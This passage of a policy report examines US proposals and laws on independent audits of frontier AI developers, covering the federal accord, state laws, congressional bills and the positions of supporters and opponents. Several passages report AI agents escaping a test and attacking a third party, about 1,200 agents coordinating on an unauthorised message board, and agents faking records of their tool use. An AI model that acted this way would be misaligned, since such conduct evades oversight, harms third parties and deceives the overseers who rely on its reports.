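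These agreements were at first more public than the White House framework, but the Commerce Department's web page announcing them soon disappeared, and its address later redirected to CAISI's general site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, though it still issues guidance. With the NSA and CISA, it released ten practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The advice fits the accidents of 2026 well, but following it is voluntary.

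CAISI's main problem is its small size. Its $10 million a year would pay for at most ten moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audits, with nothing left for research or standards. Its leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall was its newly appointed director in May, but by November it had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press. The administration has renamed the centre and given it more companies to test, but neither change helps much if it lacks the staff.

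### The White House accord of 29 September

The administration first endorsed private audits at the end of September, when Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign. Trump did not cancel the June framework, so the accord is better understood as a second voluntary scheme alongside it than as a replacement. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought the White House had apparently reversed direction since June, from government scrutiny to self-policing.

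Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers in detail. Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates for each layer, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
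| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any faults | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The accord improves on the June order in scope. It covers how models behave as well as how well they hack, and it applies during training, when several of the year's accidents happened. It also sends the outside findings to the board, so executives could not easily withhold bad results.

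But the audit promise is weak. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord specifies no common testing method. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is loose, since an evaluator might test one model without examining how the company makes decisions. The auditor or evaluator also checks only whether the company's controls work as the company intended. The accord doesn't tie the audit to a release, require the company to publish the findings or set a penalty for breaking the promise, though Trump called it "morally binding".

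In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors, and the headline calls the problem a "giant loophole". Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do the work. Her question is still a good one, because the accord creates no board to inspect AI auditors like the one that inspects financial auditors.

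The December dates add some pressure, because journalists and members of Congress can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. They also leave very little time for an audit. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board committee's target date, and the ten-week audit described earlier would not end until March. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so an auditor who started earlier might not know what to audit against. At its first meeting, the committee will probably have to rely mostly on what management reports.

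The White House named no auditor for any of the six companies in its 3 December announcement, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic and OpenAI may try to count evaluators they already work with, such as METR, as their auditors. That would be a reasonable start, and for Anthropic at least, it would bring in people with much deeper access than the accord requires. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI would be a better test of whether the accord changes anything, because they have worked less with embedded evaluators.

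### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office help lead it. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

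One of Clayton's two tasks that bear on audits is to see that the companies carry out the accord. After the group's first meeting, in mid-October, he said it had set "a protocol and path" for this, according to the conservative site RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The December dates are the first visible result. But he cannot fine a company that misses them, so he has to rely on publicity, the companies' wish for good relations with the White House and their memory of what happened in June.

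He must also report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play in regulating it. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027, after the accord's December dates. The group has asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last two go beyond the hacking abilities that the June order covers. If the advisers take them seriously, they will have to consider who should check companies' claims about biological weapons and loss of control, and whether a voluntary promise is enough.

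Trump's statements give little reason to expect him to support compulsory audits. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising fears about loss of control, as Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. After the accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The midterm elections have not obviously changed his mind. After the December meeting, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that he still did not share experts' fears and maintained that AI development could not be slowed. The meeting set dates for existing promises but did not make any enforceable.

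Trump objects more to slowing companies down than to federal control. When he signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said developers needed "a central source of approval", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. He was arguing against 50 sets of state rules, not proposing a federal licence, but the remark is consistent with what his administration did in June, when officials decided which customers could use new models. A bill that gave the federal government the final say and overrode state laws might appeal to him more than his comments on safety suggest, if he believed it would not delay American releases. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would be harder for him to accept because it would let stricter state laws survive.

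## What do the states already require?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made frontier developers hire independent auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted five laws on frontier models or the people who audit them, but only the Illinois law makes a developer hire an auditor.

| Law | Main sponsors | Signed by | Start | Rule on audits |
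|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Senator Scott Wiener | Gavin Newsom, September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Assemblymember Alex Bores, Senator Andrew Gounardes | Kathy Hochul, December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Senator Mary Edly-Allen, Representative Daniel Didech | JB Pritzker, July 2026 | 1 January 2027, audits a year later | Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year |
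| SB 813 (California) | Senator Jerry McNerney | Gavin Newsom, September 2026 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Auditors may apply for state recognition |
| AB 1405 (California) | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Gavin Newsom, September 2026 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Auditors must register |

Every sponsor and governor in the table is a Democrat, though the Illinois law also had strong Republican support.

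### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Wiener also wrote, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. From January 2026, it would have required developers to have an outside auditor check each year whether they had complied with the bill's safety rules, and to publish a redacted copy of the report. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. But developers would have judged that risk themselves and could have released a model without waiting for the auditor.

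In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill sorted models by size and cost, so it could miss a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous. He did not single out the audits. His objection is a fair criticism of computing thresholds but a weak reason to reject audits, and a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold.

Before SB 53 passed, experts whom Governor Newsom had convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design their own safety practices and outsiders would get enough evidence to check them. SB 53 did much more to let companies design their own practices than to give outsiders that evidence.

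California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months. Frontier developers of any size must publish transparency reports and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

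The law left out SB 1047's annual audit and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. A July 2025 draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Suppose Dunmore, the invented very large developer, promises in its framework to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, but its staff skip the test to meet a deadline. That breaks SB 53, but nobody outside the company is likely to find out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not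 enough".

### How New York lost its audit duty

When Bores and Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act in 2025, it also required a yearly independent audit. Lawmakers removed that requirement as the bill moved through the legislature. The version passed that June still barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither law requires independent audits.

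Hochul had a reasonable case for matching California's law, because a company can then prepare one set of documents for both states. But New York also copied the law's main gap. New York did keep a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

### Illinois's annual audit

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 six days later. LegiScan lists no House amendment. The Republican leaders in both chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie, co-sponsored the bill. When Governor Pritzker signed it, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but that many of them were "captive to special interests", Capitol News Illinois reported.

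The Illinois audit duty applies to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois law has no spending test. Of the three invented companies, only Dunmore would clearly need an auditor in Illinois. Portway earned $900 million over three years. If that revenue was spread evenly, it earned $300 million a year, so it would need an auditor under the federal bill but not in Illinois. Larkfield has no revenue, so it would not need an auditor under either.

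Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to check whether the company substantially complied with the section that sets out most of its safety duties. That section requires the company to follow its own safety framework, publish transparency reports and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The auditor must explain any material departures, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

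This is a compliance audit, so a company with a lax framework could pass. But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. An auditor could therefore argue that the job includes comparing Dunmore's public statements with its internal test results. That comparison would make the audit much more useful than just checking that every document exists.

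Illinois does not license auditors. The company picks a firm that has demonstrated competence and has employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. Like the FRONTIER Act, the law does not expressly stop the auditor from selling the company consulting services.

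The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The law is less clear about whether "materials" includes the model itself, and it doesn't require the auditor to run any tests. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those limits reduce the risk of leaks, but comparing thousands of test logs without copying anything would be very slow.

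Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and explain why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted version. They can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply, so they may never see the full text. This is a serious weakness, because the officials who enforce the law would have to rely on the company's judgment about what to hide from them.

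Illinois will require large companies to hire an auditor from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Its requirement to have a framework takes effect on the same day, so the first auditors will have only a short record of compliance to examine, although California has required similar frameworks from the biggest companies since 2026. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by a technology supplier, puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

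A developer can release a model without waiting for the audit. The closest thing to a condition on release is a filing requirement. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee.

Illinois can also let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, if the federal audit and incident reporting requirements are equivalent or stricter. The White House accord of September 2026 probably would not qualify, because it is voluntary. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act also reserves AI regulation to the state and overrides local rules.

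### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for auditors rather than requiring developers to hire them.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". The FRONTIER Act uses the same name for its auditors, but it would require companies to use them, which SB 813 does not. To win recognition, an auditor would submit its qualifications, tests and methods, and the agency would consider its expertise, its independence and how it handles conflicts of interest. The auditor could accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but not one that depended on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance after a cybersecurity lapse.

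Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no one has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate a model in California. Dunmore could therefore ignore the system and release its next model as planned.

An earlier version of the bill gave companies a stronger reason to volunteer for audits. State-approved private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The person suing could have rebutted this with evidence. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it. This is better for people harmed by AI, since a company could otherwise have chosen a lenient certifier and used the certificate in court. But it also means developers have little to gain from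 an audit beyond a better reputation and some helpful evidence.

AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid financial and business ties that could impair their independence, and they may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

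Legislators weakened one of these rules before passing the law. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could give a company a favourable report and then immediately apply for a job there. Bauer-Kahan herself has warned that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

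On 18 September, nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out faster and to convene experts on stronger rules. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the experts were to consider ideas including placing a verification organisation inside each frontier company to check the company's safety framework.

Under the recommendations, published on 18 November, California would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. One of the experts was Gillian Hadfield, whose earlier work on private regulators helped inspire the FRONTIER Act's licensed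 auditors.

If the legislature adopted these recommendations, California's rules would go well beyond Illinois's, because outsiders would test models before release and the state could intervene. But the recommendations are not binding, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue them.

### Federal pressure on the states

President Trump tried to discourage such laws without waiting for Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, except on subjects such as child safety.

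SB 53 still took effect three weeks later as planned. The pressure had more effect on HB 286, a Utah bill that had not yet passed. The bill, proposed by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It would also have required child protection plans from companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors.

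On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, perhaps not only because of the letter. HB 286 relied mostly on disclosure and partly concerned children, and the order had promised to spare child-protection laws, so the White House seems to have objected to more than the burden of any one rule. Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate and could try again in 2027.

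The June draft of the Great American AI Act proposed a three-year freeze on state laws. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, Fiefia among them, signed a letter opposing the freeze. They warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Even a narrow freeze could be used this way, because a company could argue in court that it covers any state AI law and delay enforcement until the case ended.

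Illinois and California enacted their audit laws after the order and the letter, so federal pressure has not stopped the larger Democratic states. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is a greater threat to the Illinois audit requirement, though Trahan's revision would preserve that requirement.

### The first year of SB 53

No audit under the Illinois law has taken place, so the only practical experience comes from California's law, SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The report is more a guide to carrying out the law than a measurement of its effects. They regard SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and as a critical first step that should be followed by others.

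A year after the law passed, some basic questions are still treated as open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The level of detail matters a great deal for audits. If Dunmore promises "appropriate testing" in its framework, an auditor can rarely find a breach, but a promise to run five named tests before every release is easy to check.

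Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the law gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation sees no systematic way to do so. The two views are compatible because California receives documents from companies and can sue over false ones, but SB 53 gives it no auditor to identify them. The Carnegie report itself says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

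It also calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. But under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in physically hurt no one, so the loss of control alone would not have required OpenAI to report it, though a separate rule on models that deceive their developers might have. Newsom's September order asked the experts to close this gap.

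Illinois copied the same definition into a law that its governor signed days before the break-in. Auditors there will therefore be able to certify that a company reported every critical safety incident even if it didn't report that its models had escaped from a test and attacked third parties, as long as no one was injured. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't require an injury for loss of control to count, so on this point the federal bill would be stricter than the state laws it might displace.

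## Who supports mandatory audits, and who opposes them?

The argument in Washington is more about the terms of outside audits of frontier developers than about whether to have them. In September 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, as Saxena reported. Congress still hasn't passed an audit requirement. The members who favour one want different versions, and some powerful people want no new rules.

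### Members of Congress on the record

A House bill has one sponsor, who introduces it, and any number of cosponsors, who add their names, so PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) lists Trahan as a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act even though she wrote it with Obernolte. The last seven people in the table have published an outline or principles, or have talked about a bill still under negotiation, but none has yet committed to a final text on audits or testing.

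| Name | Party and office | Role | Measure or statement | Date | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte | Republican, House, California | Sponsor | FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Private audits; emergency power to block |
| Josh Gottheimer | Democrat, House, New Jersey | Sponsor | American AI Security Act | November 2026 | Government tests; release waits for the review |
| Josh Hawley | Republican, Senate, Missouri | Sponsor | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 2025 | Government tests; no deployment without them |
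| Lori Trahan | Democrat, House, Massachusetts | Cosponsor and co-author | FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | As Obernolte |
| Scott Franklin | Republican, House, Florida | Cosponsor | FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | As Obernolte |
| Erin Houchin | Republican, House, Indiana | Cosponsor | FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | As Obernolte |
| Scott Peters | Democrat, House, California | Cosponsor | FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | As Obernolte |
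| Suhas Subramanyam | Democrat, House, Virginia | Cosponsor | FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | As Obernolte |
| Mike Lawler | Republican, House, New York | Cosponsor | American AI Security Act | November 2026 | As Gottheimer |
| Richard Blumenthal | Democrat, Senate, Connecticut | Cosponsor | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 2025 | As Hawley |
| Sara Jacobs | Democrat, House, California | Outline only | SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | Outside review; emergency power to block |
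| Celeste Maloy | Republican, House, Utah | Outline only | SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | As Jacobs |
| Don Beyer | Democrat, House, Virginia | Outline only | SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | As Jacobs |
| Maria Cantwell | Democrat, Senate, Washington | Principles only | Six-point framework | October 2026 | Government tests and private audits; power to block not settled |
| Amy Klobuchar | Democrat, Senate, Minnesota | Statement | Senate talks | September 2026 | Tests with government experts |
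| Ted Cruz | Republican, Senate, Texas | Statement | Senate talks | September and October 2026 | A role for "independent judges", not defined |
| John Thune | Republican, Senate, South Dakota | Statement | Senate talks | July 2026 | Rules on "catastrophic risks"; tester not settled |

The two senators' 2025 bill is among the strictest proposals. The Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no developer could deploy such a model without taking part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The tests would cover loss of control, "scheming behavior", and threats to civil liberties and competition, so the department would need expertise well beyond weapons and hacking.

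Members of Congress who signed on to the FRONTIER Act did not all have the same reason. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Franklin praised the bill for sparing smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape", while Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step. They could easily disagree over an amendment to strengthen it.

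### Why support grew in September 2026

On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent review of the Hugging Face break-in. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Agents faked records of the tools they used in about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, though only on a small scale.

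Two weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That figure is one scientist's judgment, but members of Congress had rarely heard anything like it from inside a leading company. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported that the response was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff. It included members who seldom spoke about AI rules, and more Democrats than Republicans.

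Much of this happened on Wednesday 9 September. Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee he led was investigating the break-in, and Blumenthal wrote to the company separately. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, invited colleagues to a private briefing the following week on AI's risks. Cruz said on television that "this is scary stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. A year earlier, he had led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

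On 15 September ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked the leaders of both parties to advance AI legislation quickly. The signatories included Obernolte, Trahan, Franklin, Jacobs and Beyer. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that they complained OpenAI took roughly a week to learn of its own model's attack, and said Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". That is a better argument for audits than Coxon's resignation, because outsiders could not easily check Coxon's warning, while the August review gave them details of what had gone wrong. No federal law had obliged OpenAI to let anyone investigate.

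The letter called for independent oversight but did not choose between the bills. The House then left for a recess that lasted through the midterm elections.

### What divides the supporters

Gottheimer and Klobuchar want government experts to examine models, while the FRONTIER Act's supporters mostly prefer private auditors. One of those supporters, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, likes outside evaluation because it would build expertise beyond what he calls "exec branch scrambles". He is quoted in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published in July. Some of those quoted have a stake in the idea. Fathom, a non-profit, developed and promoted the system of licensed private verifiers, and AVERI exists to make outside auditing universal.

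Even so, Fathom (2026) does not think audits are enough. It also wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The two camps therefore disagree less than it seems. Government testers could cover the subjects that require secret knowledge and private auditors could cover the rest, as Cantwell's framework suggests.

Agreement is harder to reach on state law. Peters and Obernolte both want a single national standard. On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals asked the Senate instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies. Republicans are split too. Of the 203 state legislators who opposed the freeze on state laws in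 June, 98 were Republicans, 104 were Democrats and one was an independent, Axios reported. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that began supporting the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, also signed the September letter. The two positions are hard to reconcile under the July bill, but Trahan's November revision would remove the conflict. AVERI proposed a smaller change that would keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

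Supporters also disagree about the power to block a release. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, objected that developers would decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it. He credited the bill for its emergency power but thought the initial release decision was too important to leave to companies with a strong incentive to release. By September, ARI and its allies wanted binding government safety standards and more examination of models before deployment.

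Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the FRONTIER Act as "light-touch". The bill has gathered endorsements from people who want strict regulation and from people who want as little regulation as possible, but requiring models to pass an audit before release would probably drive some of these supporters away. Charlie Bullock called the bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced, but thought that passing it "still seems like a pretty heavy lift".

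### The opponents' reasons

Johnson made the most direct argument against legislation. He told CNN on 13 September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people building it, and that any regulation should be a partnership with the companies, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Beyer replied three days later that Congress could not wait for a disaster and that the recent cyberattacks had already made the risks clear.

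Johnson is right that legislators should not design technical tests, but the FRONTIER Act would leave the methods to licensed specialists, just as Congress requires public companies to have their accounts audited without deciding how auditors should check each invoice. His argument is stronger against a detailed technical law than against a requirement to give qualified outsiders access. Companies know their systems best, but the ten members complained that OpenAI had missed what its own agents were doing.

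President Trump argued the next day that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China. The government can use its existing powers to stop a model, as it did to Anthropic in June, but those powers don't give officials a way to identify which models need stopping.

Other opponents questioned the motives of the people raising the alarm. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that donate to liberal causes. Some of those groups have ties to Anthropic staff. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. His motives matter less because the case for audits does not depend on his word. The Hugging Face review was already public when he resigned.

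Trade groups have mostly fought over state laws. In May, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reported. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, assuming businesses would adopt AI faster.

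The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which states enacted 131 in 2025 alone, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of auditing a handful of companies that each spend billions of dollars on AI. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has warned that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" might provoke lawsuits. That warning doesn't obviously apply to the FRONTIER Act, whose duties rise with a company's size. Trahan's office did not quote CCIA among the supporting organisations, but CCIA might accept audits in exchange for preemption.

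Business opinion also varies. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan after the elections that would make incident reporting mandatory and let the government halt models that pose a catastrophic risk.

### Company lobbying and campaign money

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told members of Congress at a roundtable in Washington that the company supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for licensed auditors but has not endorsed the whole bill. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

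The endorsement matters because the licensed audit is the more demanding of the bill's two kinds. But OpenAI could still oppose other parts of the bill, such as the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a model. Joseph Miller, who founded the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that the companies probably wouldn't take strong enough measures "without the government stepping in".

Anthropic often asks for stronger rules than its competitors, but its draft bill of October sets a high threshold for stopping a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents companies have disclosed came close to causing the deaths or the billion dollars of damage the draft specifies, so officials would have to base their case on near misses.

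Elon Musk's xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, sued over Colorado's AI Act, as did the Justice Department. The state replaced the act in May before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Musk signed the White House accord four months later, so his company may object less to promising an audit than to state mandates.

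Public statements are an incomplete guide to what the companies want. Hindustan Times reported in September that OpenAI and others say they welcome sensible rules but have at times privately warned against steps they consider too burdensome. The industry has also spent millions of dollars on lobbyists, advertisements and events.

Industry political groups were spending tens of millions of dollars more on the elections. They generally backed candidates in one-sided races, and sometimes different groups backed opposing sides, so their spending cancelled out. Spending on a candidate who was going to win anyway may buy goodwill, but it is little evidence of what voters think. The results therefore don't show that either side's money decided the future of AI regulation.

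### Polls and the midterm elections

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, according to Hendrix. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

Neither figure measures support for mandatory testing. People who want more regulation may be thinking of fake videos or children's chatbots, and NBC's result combines AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their effect on electricity supplies. Pollsters could measure support better by asking whether the government should require an outside test before a company releases a powerful model, and then whether respondents would still want the test if it delayed new products. Still, the two polls suggest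 that a politician would risk little by voting for some kind of AI law, even in a Republican district.

The elections gave Democrats a Senate majority of 56 to 44 and at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided in Lau and colleagues' count of 1 December. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to replace Johnson as speaker in January. Chuck Schumer, also of New York, will remain the Senate Democrats' leader.

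Democrats have not agreed on who should write an AI bill. Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Bill Foster of Illinois talked to Jeffries in September about a special House committee on AI, and in October he declined to rule it out. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee on AI but lost the leadership election to Schumer, who has not taken a position.

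Without a special committee, the existing committees will keep control. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would put her framework ahead of what Cruz and Klobuchar had been drafting. Patty Murray of Washington, who joined the calls for new rules in September, is the senior Democrat on the committee that allocates federal money. As its chair, she could help audits a lot by funding CAISI properly. In the House, the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, so their new chairs will have a large say in whether Trahan's revision gets a hearing.

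On 19 November, Beyer, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which they co-chair. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 other founding members, seven of them Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) called their membership notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including Moran, eight of the 29 members are Republicans, and three of those eight are from Utah, where the White House had helped to stop a Republican's AI bill.

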